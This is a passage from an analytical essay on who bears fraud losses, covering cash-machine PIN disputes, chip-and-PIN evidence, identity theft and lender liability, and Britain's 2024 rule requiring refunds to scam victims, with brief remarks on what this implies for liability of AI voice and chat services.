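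One of Anderson's figures supports half of the claim, namely that American banks spent less. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but salesmen told him that by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had installed security modules, the tamper-resistant computers that keep PINs secret from a bank's own programmers. So bearing the losses had not driven most of these banks to buy the recommended protection.

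Moore tries to test the general idea with losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023. Losses from crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay came to $628 million, compared with $11.5 billion from crimes where the victim usually bears the loss, such as investment fraud and scams in which the customer makes the payment. He attributes the gap to incentives. However, he is comparing different crimes, and a fake investment can take someone's life savings whatever the law says about refunds. Victims who get a refund from the bank also have less reason to contact the FBI.

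The history of cash-machine fraud is therefore good evidence that banks overlook their own faults when customers pay for them, but weak evidence of how much fraud a different rule would have prevented.

### When a correct PIN became proof

Between 2003 and 2006 British banks introduced "chip and PIN", in which a chip proves that the card is genuine and the customer enters a PIN instead of signing. Chips were much harder to copy than magnetic strips, but the switch from signatures to PINs made fraud harder for customers to dispute. An expert can examine a forged signature, and under British law a bank could not use its contract to make a customer pay for a forged cheque. A thief who enters the right PIN leaves nothing comparable to examine, so the customer has to explain how the thief could have known it.

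In 2009 a county court in Nottingham decided one of the few such disputes to reach a British judge. A man denied making eight withdrawals, worth £2,100, from two machines near his home. He had gone to the bank the morning after the last one, when it still held the detailed authentication data. But the bank kept such data for only 180 days, and by the trial it had only a log that its own specialist had to interpret. The judge accepted the log. He relied partly on expert evidence that nobody knew of a successful attack on the chip system at a cash machine, and partly on the location of the machines. He concluded that the customer had made the withdrawals, authorised them, or been grossly negligent with his card and PIN, without deciding which.

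The judge may well have been right to find for the bank. The customer had a history of losing cards, and the withdrawals stopped just before he reported them, which would be an odd coincidence if a stranger had made them. But Judd had won against similar evidence, and in Nottingham the missing data could have helped settle whether the chip was used. Murdoch, Becker and colleagues report in *Are Payment Card Contracts Unfair?* that the customer had to pay £15,000 of the bank's costs, about seven times the sum in dispute.

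Bank records of PIN use can be wrong. Researchers showed that a thief could put a small device between a stolen card and a shop's terminal, so that the terminal recorded a correct PIN while the card recorded a signature. One bank refused to refund a British customer whose card a thief had used in Turkey, because the merchant had reported that a PIN was used. The customer obtained the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed.

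Lawmakers knew about the problem. In *Security Protocols and Evidence*, Murdoch and Anderson compare two versions of the EU's Payment Services Directive. Under the 2005 draft, a record that someone had used a card or PIN "shall not, of itself, be sufficient" to prove that the customer had authorised the payment or been grossly negligent. In the final 2007 version, such a record was "not necessarily" sufficient, which left room to argue that it sometimes was. They explain the change by citing a 2002 submission in which Barclays opposed any weakening of its records as evidence. Because the submission predates the draft by three years, it can't show why the wording changed, though it does show what one bank wanted.

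Britain adopted the directive's rules and strengthened them in its Payment Services Regulations of 2017. A bank must now prove that a disputed payment was properly authenticated and free of technical faults. If it alleges fraud or gross negligence, it must give the customer supporting evidence. Unlike American law, the British rules still take the customer's carelessness into account.

### Rules that customers could not follow

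A test of gross negligence depends on what customers have promised to do. Murdoch and colleagues found that HSBC told British customers to keep their security details unique to their accounts, while the banks' trade association had advised people to use one PIN for all their cards. Murdoch and colleagues also surveyed 241 people in Britain and found that 42.5% shared a PIN with someone, usually a partner, and 23% used a card PIN for something else, most often to unlock a phone. Many participants had several PINs and used some only a few times a year.

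The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and banks, could infer that a customer had failed to protect a PIN without direct evidence. In one case, a thief had used a stolen card with the correct PIN, and the customer denied having written it down. Because she had not used the card that day, the adjudicator reasoned that the thief probably hadn't watched her enter the PIN and that she had most likely kept it with the card, so she bore the loss. Murdoch and colleagues argue that a thief could have learned the PIN from another card or a phone, or bypassed the PIN check. They cite research that found a thief could guess a PIN for about one in 11 stolen wallets.

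Becker, Hutchings and colleagues (2016), in *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement*, examined the terms of 30 banks in 25 countries and found many too vague to follow. Some allowed customers to write down a disguised PIN, while six banks banned writing it down at all. The researchers then asked 151 people in Germany, Britain and the United States whether a woman should get her money back after a thief stole her purse and made several large cash withdrawals with her card before she could cancel it. Before reading any terms, 82% of the British and 77% of the American participants said yes. After they read the terms of a bank from their own country, the British figure fell to 67% and the American one rose to 96%.

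In practice the gap may be narrower. Among participants who described a fraud of their own, 80% in Britain and 82% in the United States mentioned a full refund, but only 14% did in Germany, which had the same EU law as Britain. These groups were tiny, and the German figure seems to represent one person out of seven. The larger British Crime Survey for 2008/09 found that 44% of card-fraud victims had not got all their money back. That figure doesn't measure how many of them a different burden of proof would have helped.

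### Moving losses between firms

American card networks took another approach when they introduced chips. Before October 2015, the bank that had issued a card usually absorbed the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. After that, the loss fell on whichever side had failed to adopt chips. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop's terminal could read only magnetic stripes, the shop's side paid. Customers kept the protection of Regulation E, so neither side could save money by blaming them.

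The Federal Reserve estimated that between 2015 and 2016, fraud on cards used in person fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while fraud on cards used remotely, mostly online, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total fraud increased. Chips don't prevent fraud when a customer types a card number into a website. The shift to remote fraud is an example of displacement, in which offenders move to channels or tools that a rule does not cover, although some of the increase would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more.

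Britain had already seen the same shift. Losses from card, cheque and online-banking fraud rose from £503 million in 2005 to £704 million in 2008, fell to £411 million in 2011, then rose again to £519 million in 2013. Counterfeiting increased at first because customers now typed their PINs in shops, where criminals could tamper with the terminals. It took five years to fall back to its old level. By 2014, remote purchases accounted for £331.5 million of losses, compared with £47.8 million from counterfeit cards and £59.7 million from stolen ones.

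So a liability shift can get firms to install a safeguard without reducing fraud overall. Merchants already bore most losses from remote purchases, yet those losses had kept growing. A firm that bears the losses from fraud has a reason to prevent it but still needs a way to do so.

### Two hypotheses for AI

The history of cash machines suggests that victims of AI misuse will do badly if the only useful logs belong to the company whose model the offender used, and that company can decide how long to keep them. In the invented kidnapping, if the voice service deletes the recording and script after a month, the father may never be able to show what the service could have noticed. Murdoch and Anderson propose that banks keep all the data needed to check a disputed transaction, in a form that an opposing expert can examine. They accept that logs kept on a card create a privacy risk. The risk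 would be greater for a voice or chat service, because its logs contain what its honest customers said.

The other hypothesis is that AI companies will find more of their own faults if they have to prove their safeguards worked than if victims have to prove the safeguards failed. Banks are an easier case, because a cardholder knows which bank to complain to and both sides agree on how much money is gone. The father would first have to find out which service had cloned the voice, and until he did, no company could be given the burden of proof.

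## Who carried the burden of identity theft?

In new-account fraud, one form of identity theft, an impostor applies in the victim's name for a loan, a credit card or a phone contract, and the firm mistakenly approves it. The victim finds out when somebody asks her to pay. She has often never dealt with the firm, whereas a cardholder who disputes a withdrawal at least has an account with the bank. Her position resembles that of the daughter in the invented kidnapping, who had no contract with the service that cloned her voice.

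### Borrowing in someone else's name

An American who applies for credit usually gives a name, an address, a date of birth and a Social Security number, which the government issues for taxes and pensions. The lender uses these details to get the applicant's file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders. If the file shows a good history, the lender opens the account. An impostor who gives another person's details can therefore borrow in her name, spend the money and disappear. The lender reports the unpaid debt to the bureau, the bureau adds it to the real person's file, and other lenders who see it may turn her down. To have the debt removed, she has to persuade both the lender and the bureau that she didn't borrow the money.

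The fraud works because lenders use the Social Security number to find an applicant's file, and many have also used it to verify the applicant's identity. The number is good for finding the right file, but knowing it is weak evidence of identity because employers, hospitals and insurers all keep copies of it.

Several parties could have stopped the fraud. Whoever held the number could have guarded it better. The lender could have compared the application with the bureau's file, or written to the address in that file before lending. The bureau could have withheld the file when the addresses didn't match. The victim could have blocked access to her file in advance, but nobody consulted her when the application was made.

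In 2021 the US Justice Department surveyed people aged 16 or over about identity theft in the previous year. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) estimates from their answers that 23.9 million people, about 9% of that population, had been victims. Most had suffered misuse of an existing card or account, where Regulation E and similar rules limit customers' losses. For about 759,000 victims, the latest incident involved only new-account fraud.

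Those 759,000 new-account victims fared worse than victims of credit card misuse. Among those who reported a direct loss, the average was $3,430 for new-account victims and $620 for credit card victims. Severe distress was also more common among new-account victims, at 17.5% compared with 5.4%. But direct losses include money that a company later refunded. Only 9% of new-account victims were out of pocket when interviewed, by an average of $1,900.

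New-account victims who had resolved their problems spent an average of 5.3 hours doing so, and half spent two hours or less. Claims Journal's *Statistics Indicate 1 in 14 Fell Prey to Identity Theft in 2012* (2013) reported an average of about 30 hours from the 2012 survey, but that group also included victims of other misuse of personal information. The department has since redesigned its questions, so the drop may be due as much to the new questions as to better treatment of victims. Neither figure includes lost credit. The legal scholar Daniel Solove points out on his TeachPrivacy blog that victims put off loans and purchases while their records are wrong.

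### The vigilant consumer

*Stolen identities*, a 2007 paper by the sociologists Whitson and Haggerty, described what institutions were telling people to do about identity theft. They told consumers to carry few cards, put passwords on their accounts and change them regularly, check every statement carefully as soon as it arrived, and lock up their documents. Consumers were also supposed to shred receipts, insurance forms, credit offers and even the address labels on magazines. Whitson and Haggerty later called this work "the care of the virtual self". The virtual self is the version of a person that exists in databases.

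In her master's thesis, *Assumed Identities*, Whitson (2006) analysed what police forces, other government bodies and companies published about identity theft. She argues that institutions promoted personal vigilance as the best form of prevention because doing so relieved them of accountability. In her account, this produces a "hyper-vigilant subject" who constantly watches for a risk they can hardly reduce.

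Whitson opens with ChoicePoint, a company that kept records on nearly every American adult. It sent the files of almost 140,000 people to thieves posing as debt collectors, insurers and check-cashing firms, and only later noticed that the thieves' applications had come from copy shops. Those people could not have prevented this by shredding their own documents. A ChoicePoint spokesman said "We're not to blame" when the company disclosed the breach in February 2005, five months after discovering it.

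Companies also sold protection against identity theft. American Express marketed two kinds of identity-theft insurance to its cardholders, even though it guaranteed that they would not have to pay for fraudulent charges. Credit bureaus offered similar services, so a bureau could earn money both from lenders who checked a person's file and from that person, if they feared what might appear in it.

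In *'Alter Reality'*, Marron (2008) examined how the state, lenders, credit bureaus and consumer groups describe the risk of impostors opening consumer credit accounts in the United States, and how they decide who should manage it. He regards the danger as real, an unintended result of the information systems that a credit-dependent economy uses to identify its customers. In *Identity theft vulnerability* (2009), Torin Monahan makes the related argument that the construction of this crime is a form of neoliberal governance, which leaves citizens to protect themselves through the market.

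This research is good evidence of what institutions told people. It can't show how many people obeyed, or how much theft there would have been if the institutions had acted differently. Whitson and Haggerty make one claim about causes, that most identity theft starts with careless data handling by large organisations, and cite research that traces up to 70% of cases to leaks inside organisations.

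Other estimates are much lower. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti list three in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*: 12% in a telephone survey where 56% of the victims did not know the cause, 35% in another survey, and 26.5% of the Secret Service cases in which investigators could identify the source. In 2021 only 29% of new-account victims knew how the offender got their details. So nobody can say with much confidence where stolen identities come from. But the case against lenders doesn't depend on the source, because the fraud succeeded only if a lender accepted the number from the wrong person, whoever lost it.

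### What lenders accepted

In 2003 Solove attributed identity theft to an "architecture of vulnerability". He argued that businesses and government agencies had built systems in which personal information circulates freely, outside the control of the people it describes, and that thieves merely take advantage of these systems. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, thought the problem was too little information, because a lender that knows almost nothing about the impostor or the victim cannot tell them apart.

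In *Known and Unknown, Property and Contract*, Grimmelmann explains why circulating more personal information can either help or hinder identity theft. An impostor succeeds if he can answer every question about the victim that the lender knows how to ask. More information helps thieves answer, but it also gives lenders more to ask about. Finding out which effect is stronger requires looking at real cases.

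Since 2003, American victims of identity theft have had a right to obtain the application records from a firm that did business with their impostor. Chris Hoofnagle persuaded victims to request these records and share them with him, and published the results in 2009 as *Internalizing Identity Theft*. Only six people completed the study, five of whom he had recruited through ID Watchdog, a company that helps victims. Two others dropped out because they found the subject too upsetting.

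Impostors had filed 16 applications for credit or medical services in the names of the six participants. Schneier on Security's *Externalities and Identity Theft* quotes a press report that almost all the applications were full of errors and all had succeeded. Grimmelmann writes that every application got something basic wrong, such as the address, the date of birth or the spelling of the victim's name. Solove reports that Grimmelmann was himself a participant, and that the department store Kohl's had given his impostor credit on a form that misspelled his name and left out much of the information.

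The 16 successes out of 16 don't show how often lenders catch impostors, because Hoofnagle could obtain records only from firms that had dealt with an impostor and could not see the applications that lenders had caught. The errors also mean little unless we know how often honest people make them. Someone who moved last month, for example, will give an address that doesn't match her file. Even with six people, though, the study establishes that some lenders had enough information to expose the impostor and didn't use it.

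Hoofnagle thinks lenders had an economic reason not to check applications more carefully. Checks cost money and drive away customers, while part of the cost of a fraud falls on someone who is not a customer. Solove compares this to Ford's decision to leave a known defect in the Pinto, a 1970s car, because the company calculated that paying damages would be cheaper than fixing the defect.

### Should the lender pay?

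Hoofnagle proposed strict liability for lenders, so that a firm that gave credit to the wrong person would have to compensate the real one.

Suppose a lender can run an extra check on 10,000 applications for $30,000, and the check would stop ten frauds. Each fraud costs the lender $2,000 and costs the victim $1,500 in time, trouble and lost credit. The lender would save only $20,000, so it skips the check, although the frauds do $35,000 of damage. If it also had to pay the victims' $15,000, it would save money by running the check. A negligence rule could in principle have the same effect, but each victim would have to prove which checks a reasonable lender would have made. She can't see the lender's fraud figures and would be suing over a few hours of her time.

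One objection is that businesses already bear most of the cost. Romanosky and colleagues cite the economists Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin, who make this argument about identity theft generally, and industry surveys from the period that put businesses' share at about 90%. If that held for new-account fraud, making lenders pay the rest would change their incentives only slightly. But the business that bears the loss may be a shop rather than the lender that approved the account, and the 90% figure counts only money, not the victim's time and distress. Courts have been reluctant to recognise those harms, as Solove complains, and a legislature that adopted Hoofnagle's rule would have to put a price on them.

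Stricter checks would also burden honest applicants. Recent immigrants and young people have short credit files, and a lender that feared liability might find it easiest to turn them away. So the proposal is better justified by fairness to the victim, who took no part in the transaction, than by any proven effect on fraud.

### Tasks for victims and duties for firms

Congress took a milder approach in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003. The table lists the act's main measures alongside two others that states pioneered.

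| Measure | What the person has to do | What firms have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud alert (2003) | Ask a credit bureau for it and renew it when it expires | A lender that sees the alert must take extra steps to verify the applicant |
| Free yearly credit report (2003) | Request it, read it and dispute any mistakes | Bureaus must supply it and investigate disputes |
| Access to the impostor's application (2003) | Ask the firm, prove her identity and perhaps supply a police report | The firm must hand over the records |
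| Red Flags Rule (under the 2003 act) | Nothing | Lenders must have a programme for spotting and responding to signs of identity theft |
| Credit freeze (free nationwide since 2018) | Ask each of the three big bureaus, and lift the freeze before applying for credit | Bureaus must withhold the file from new lenders |
| Breach notice (state laws, from 2003) | Decide what to do about the letter | A firm that loses personal data must tell the people affected |

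Only the Red Flags Rule requires nothing of the victim. An address that conflicts with the credit bureau's file is a typical red flag, so the rule covers the kind of error that Hoofnagle found. It requires lenders to have a programme but not to compensate anyone when the programme fails. Government agencies enforce the rule, and victims cannot sue under it. The FTC delayed its own enforcement until the end of 2010, after Hoofnagle had published, so his cases can't show whether the rule works.

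The other measures from 2003 place duties on firms, but mostly after the victim has acted. Obtaining the impostor's application can be very difficult, because a firm may refuse unless it has "a high degree of confidence" about who is asking. Grimmelmann notes that a victim may then have to prove her identity to the same company that accepted the impostor as her.

Free credit reports help only people who check them in time. Harrell and Thompson found that about 5% of victims of new-account fraud or other misuse of personal information discovered it through a credit report or monitoring service, while nearly half learned of it from a company or agency.

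The 2003 act also made permanent the provisions that limit states' power to override federal credit-reporting law. In the commentary *Preventing Identity Theft*, payments consultant Benson (2004) reports that this relieved bankers. Many had feared the stricter bills that state legislatures were producing in response to public anger over identity theft.

A credit freeze is probably the most effective measure individuals can take themselves, since few lenders will open an account without seeing a credit file. It doesn't protect existing accounts, where most identity theft happens, or stop impostors from opening new ones at firms that don't check the file. In *No One Is Safe*, an R Street Institute opinion piece, a victim of a health-care data breach describes locking the files at all three credit bureaus. Impostors then applied in the writer's name to Chime, an online financial services company.

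Hoofnagle had earlier argued for credit freezes as a remedy for careless lending, in an article that beSpacific's *Credit Freezes Proposed Deterent to ID Theft* summarises. Under present law a credit file stays open until its owner freezes it, so the owner has to act, and people who have never heard of freezes go unprotected. If bureaus had to keep every file frozen until its owner opened it, this would protect everybody, and lenders would have to accept slower applications.

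### Did breach notices reduce identity theft?

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and 45 states had such a law by the end of 2009. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, said it was meant to help people protect themselves and to give firms a reason to improve their security.

Because states' laws took effect at different times, Romanosky and colleagues could compare how identity-theft complaints changed in a state after its law took effect with how they changed over the same period in states without one. They used the complaints that residents of all 50 states made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, counted by half-year, which gave 800 observations. Their regression controlled for lasting differences between states, changes common to the whole country, income, unemployment, population and other reported fraud.

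Complaints fell by an average of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. In the version published in 2011, the researchers estimated a 6.1% fall. The estimate is fairly fragile. When they used complaints per 100,000 people instead, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones, and the researchers found a clear fall only when a law was about one year old.

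The researchers describe the 5.7% as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but their regression counted complaints about all identity theft. If breaches caused a quarter of the thefts, the laws must have prevented more than a fifth of those to reduce the total by 5.7%. This would be a large effect for a letter that many people ignored. They cite a survey in which 44% of identity-theft victims had disregarded breach notices. After the ChoicePoint breach, the company offered 163,000 people free credit monitoring, and fewer than 10% accepted.

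Firms may have done more than consumers, but the data cannot separate their effects, and the penalties for firms were bearable. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and a larger company later bought it. The retailer TJ Maxx put the cost of a breach of more than 47 million customer records at $178 million, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. Fred Cate, a legal scholar quoted by Romanosky and colleagues, thought notices were too weak a remedy if breaches caused harm, saying, "We're just shifting the burden to somebody else."

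The same regressions included state freeze laws and the arrival of free credit reports, and neither reduced complaints. In one version, free reports were associated with slightly more complaints, possibly because they revealed thefts that people would otherwise have missed. The researchers included these measures only as controls, so the results are only suggestive. Few people used freezes at the time, and many had to pay for them.

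### Recent numbers and synthetic identities

The FTC received more than 1.1 million reports of identity theft in 2024. For 2025, Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* gives the agency's count as 1,358,253. Both figures count complaints, so they leave out victims who only called their bank and can't be compared with the 23.9 million from the 2021 survey. Many people still seem to struggle to correct their credit files. The accounting firm KPMG (2025) notes that complaints about credit bureaus and the firms that supply their information were the largest category reported to the FTC in 2024. They made up 21% of 6.5 million reports, more than identity theft, although many will have had nothing to do with fraud.

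AI's contribution is much less clear, particularly for synthetic identities. To make one, an offender combines a real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth, or invents all three. The fake applicant has little or no credit history, like a young person applying for a first card. The number may belong to a child, who won't apply for credit for years. If it belongs to nobody, no individual victim will complain.

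The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity that helps victims, lists "AI is having an impact" first among the three trends in its *2025 ITRC Trends in Identity Report*. *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* draws on the experiences of 6,188 people who contacted the charity. But victims can seldom know how an impostor prepared an application, so helpline records cannot measure how many synthetic identities involve AI. The federal figures do not record AI involvement either.

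AI could weaken the argument that lenders can stop impostors cheaply. The impostors Hoofnagle described misspelled names and got birthdays wrong. An offender with stolen data and a language model can fill in a consistent form, and an image generator can supply a matching identity card. Lenders would then have to rely on evidence that an impostor cannot produce, such as a reply from an address or telephone number that the real person already uses. The 2018 act that made freezes free also ordered the Social Security Administration to build a service that lets lenders check, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, Social Security number and date of birth match. This helps lenders detect synthetic identities without requiring any action from the child whose number the offender took.

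## What changed when banks had to repay scam victims?

The father in the invented kidnapping sent the money himself, unlike someone whose card is stolen or in whose name a thief borrows. He fell for an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which an offender deceives a customer into telling the bank to send the offender money. The American limits on customers' losses cover only transfers that the customer did not authorise, so the father's bank would generally owe him nothing.

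Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse victims of most such scams. The rule applies whether or not the scammer used AI.

### The terms of the British rule

The customer's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned. The bank may deduct an "excess" of up to £100, and it then collects half of the refund from the firm that received the money. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

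Customers have to meet a standard of caution. They must consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report the scam promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and let it inform the police. But a bank can refuse a refund on these grounds only if the customer was grossly negligent, which is much worse than making an ordinary mistake. If a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect herself, the bank cannot hold her to this standard or deduct the £100.

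The rule doesn't cover payments to foreign accounts, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within one bank, or transfers between accounts the customer controls. It also excludes ordinary disputes with a seller, such as those over poor-quality goods.

If the father lived in Britain and the caller had used a British account, he would probably get back all but £100. The mother in California who wired $5,400 to Mexico would get nothing, because her money went abroad.

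Some British banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code.

| | Voluntary code (May 2019) | Reimbursement rule (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those that signed | All firms offering accounts that use Britain's main bank-transfer systems |
| Who pays | Generally the sending bank | Sending and receiving firms, half each |
| When a firm may refuse for lack of care | The customer did not meet the code's expectations, such as heeding warnings | The customer was grossly negligent |
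| Excess and upper limit | None | Up to £100, and £85,000 |

By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions. In 2023 its signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17%, not counting TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee. So the new rule changed a lot for firms that had not signed the code, but less for signatories. It also gave every firm a new reason to watch incoming money. Scammers collect the money through "mule" accounts, which belong to people who lend or sell access to them, and the firms holding these accounts had seldom paid for victims' losses.

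According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which made the repayment rule, customers reported about 438,300 scams in the rule's first 18 months, and firms accepted 301,500 of these claims as eligible for a refund.

### Did scams fall?

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of transfers on Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant payment system. It also received 15 survey responses and held 25 interviews. It compared the last nine months of 2023 with the rule's first year, from October 2024 to September 2025. Victims can take months to report a scam, so it counted only scams reported within six months of the payment to keep recent months from looking better than they were.

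After adjusting for a yearly summer peak, Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower under the rule, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses fell further as a share of the money people sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

The rule applied to all firms from the same day, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall but can't say how much. In its response to the evaluation, however, the Payment Systems Regulator attributed the whole £73 million to the rule.

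Scam losses had started to fall before the rule. The 14 largest banking groups reported losses of £341 million in 2023, down from £389 million in 2022. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that losses in the first half of 2024 were 18% lower than a year earlier. Frontier Economics treats most of 2024 as a transition, because the regulator had published the final terms in December 2023 and firms were preparing. That is reasonable, but those preparations can't explain the drop between 2022 and 2023. Frontier Economics also calls its estimate conservative, arguing that online payments and AI would otherwise have made scams grow. That might be true, but there was little sign of such growth in the two years before the rule.

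A bigger difficulty is that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports more scams. It put losses for 2025 at £576 million (UK Finance, 2026), which PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* describes as a 19% rise. Its figures include business customers and foreign payments, and it dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule.

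This explains only some of the discrepancy. As a check, Frontier Economics left out investment scams and sorted its own data by the date of the claim. The value of claims was then 20% higher in the second half of 2025 (with the last three months extrapolated) than in the second half of 2023. The trade association's figures show almost exactly the same rise, so neither source shows a fall on this basis.

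Scams may have fallen and then begun to rise again. The number of scam payments averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. The increase came mainly from purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that don't exist, and some offenders had started splitting one large payment into several small ones. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP cases rose another 25% in the first half of 2026, and losses rose 22%. Purchase scams made up 69% of these cases. Buyers usually notice within weeks that nothing has arrived, so most of the extra cases are unlikely to be old scams discovered late.

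### Why the worst firms improved most

The comparison between firms is better evidence that the rule had an effect. Before the rule, the firms with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total transfers, as those with the best, so they had the most to lose from paying half of each refund. Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams cut them by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut them at all. For outgoing scams, the five firms with the highest rates cut them by between 43% and 88%, while changes at the five with the lowest ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

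The decline would probably have been more even if criminals had just lost interest in bank transfers. But a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and firms with weak controls had the easiest improvements still to make. Two other measures took effect at about the same time. In October 2023 and October 2024, the regulator extended to smaller firms a service that tells customers whether the name they typed matches the account. The largest banks had offered it since 2020. On 30 October 2024, a new law let firms hold suspicious payments for longer. The name check could have helped the firms with the worst records more than the others, since many of those firms had not signed the code.

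The interviews give some support to the idea that financial liability changed what firms did. At one firm outside the code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the new liability, and the firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It installed new detection models, held risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that had signed the code mostly said the rule sped up work they already intended to do, except on incoming money, for which they too had become liable. One said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its controls on mule accounts during another big project.

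These firms had little reason to praise a rule that cost them money, although firms may flatter a regulator's policy when its evaluator interviews them. Several said unprompted that they were protecting customers anyway, and hardly any said that the regulator's other policy, publishing how each large bank performed, had changed what they did.

Some of the safeguards suit the kind of deception that AI makes easier. One bank added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is really calling the customer, and introduced new rules for detecting bank impersonation. Reports of that scam fell by more than 70%. Another bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-paid staff to speak to customers about risky payments. In romance and investment scams, this work, which bankers call "breaking the spell", can take several calls, some lasting hours. Small, one-off scam payments, such as £60 for a pair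 of shoes that doesn't exist, are much harder to stop. One firm described prevention of these payments as almost non-existent, because so many honest payments look the same.

### How much did victims get back?

Firms refunded 54% of the money lost to these scams before the rule and 65% afterwards. The share rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had followed the code and from 16% to 35% at the others. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94%, although differences in record-keeping account for some of that variation.

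The Payment Systems Regulator gives a much higher figure of 88%, or £316 million over 18 months. It divides refunds by the value of claims that firms accepted as at least partly eligible, while Frontier Economics divides them by all confirmed scam losses in its data, including many that the rule excludes. If customers lose £100 to scams and £74 of it falls within claims that firms accept, refunds of £65 are 88% of the accepted claims but 65% of the losses. The regulator also gives a figure of 97% for claims within the policy's scope. The higher figures show that firms mostly pay when they accept that they must, but the lower one is a better guide to a customer's chances of getting money back after a scam.

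Even the rise to 65% depends on how the share is measured. UK Finance's figures for personal customers, which include foreign payments and transfers within one bank, imply that firms returned 68% of losses in 2023, about 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. On that broader measure, victims overall did not recover a larger share of their losses after the rule took effect. Frontier Economics attributes the gap to differences in coverage and in how banks count recovered money. Its comparison is the better test of how the rule affected the payments it covers, but it omits money lost to scams outside the rule.

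Some inequality comes from firms' choices. Data were available for ten firms outside the code, and nine of them deducted the £100 excess, compared with five of the eleven that had followed it. The share of claims in which firms classed the customer as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. The regulator cut its proposed upper limit from £415,000 to £85,000 shortly before the rule began, but only 108 eligible claims in the first year exceeded the lower figure, though investment scams not yet reported could add to that number. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) set December 2026 as the date for a formal consultation on changes.

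### Was it worth the cost?

Frontier Economics compares the fall in scams with what firms spent on preventing them and on running the refund system.

| Change per year | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses seen in the data | +73 |
| Extra spending by firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
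| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

Refunds do not appear in the table because they move money from firms to customers without changing the total. Firms refunded a larger share of losses, but losses fell, so they paid out about as much as before. Customers therefore received the whole £73 million benefit, made up of £39 million in extra refunds and £34 million in avoided losses that they would otherwise have had to bear. Firms bore the extra spending, most of it on detection and prevention. The spending estimate comes from 17 firms and probably includes some things they would have bought anyway.

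The £18 million is the weaker of the two adjustments. Frontier Economics assumes that scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, because they tend to be large and firms have more to gain by stopping them. But customers who report a scam more than 13 months after their last payment have no right to a refund, so banks have less reason to prevent scams they expect to be reported after that. The 18-month average for investment scams, which comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a company that represents victims, suggests that many investment scam victims will miss the deadline.

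Losses on international payments by personal customers were steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Because refunds do not cover foreign payments, this £39 million increase looks like displacement, but attributing all of it to the rule may overstate the harm the rule caused. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* gives total international losses of £25.9 million for 2023 and £49.9 million for 2024, so they had nearly doubled by the end of a year in which the rule applied for less than three months. Firms' preparations for the rule could have pushed offenders towards international payments early. Anyone who attributes the fall in domestic scams in early 2024 to those preparations should also attribute some of the rise in international losses to them, and vice versa.

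Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. This growth started before the regulator settled the rule, and losses dipped slightly once the rule was in force. The data behind the £73 million already include much of this growth, so subtracting it would count it twice. Scams using transfers within a single bank, which the rule also excludes, rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000.

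Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed believed that offenders had moved to other methods. Frontier also cites a study of 1.19 million posts on underground forums, which found more discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology after firms introduced it (Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, 2025). Nobody knows how much of the British increase came from offenders switching methods. If most of it did, the measurable benefits and costs roughly cancel, and the case for the rule depends on what the table leaves out. In a survey for the regulator, 85% of victims reported long-term effects such as shame and distress, which a refund does not remove. Fairness also matters, because even a rule with no net benefit shifts losses from people who may have little money to firms that can absorb them.

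### Did customers grow careless?

Opponents of compulsory refunds predict moral hazard, meaning that customers will take less care if banks cover their losses. In the cash-machine disputes, banks grew careless when someone else bore the loss, and there is no reason in principle why customers should be different. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that a person buying expensive trainers from a stranger online will no longer bother to check the seller, because the bank will pay.

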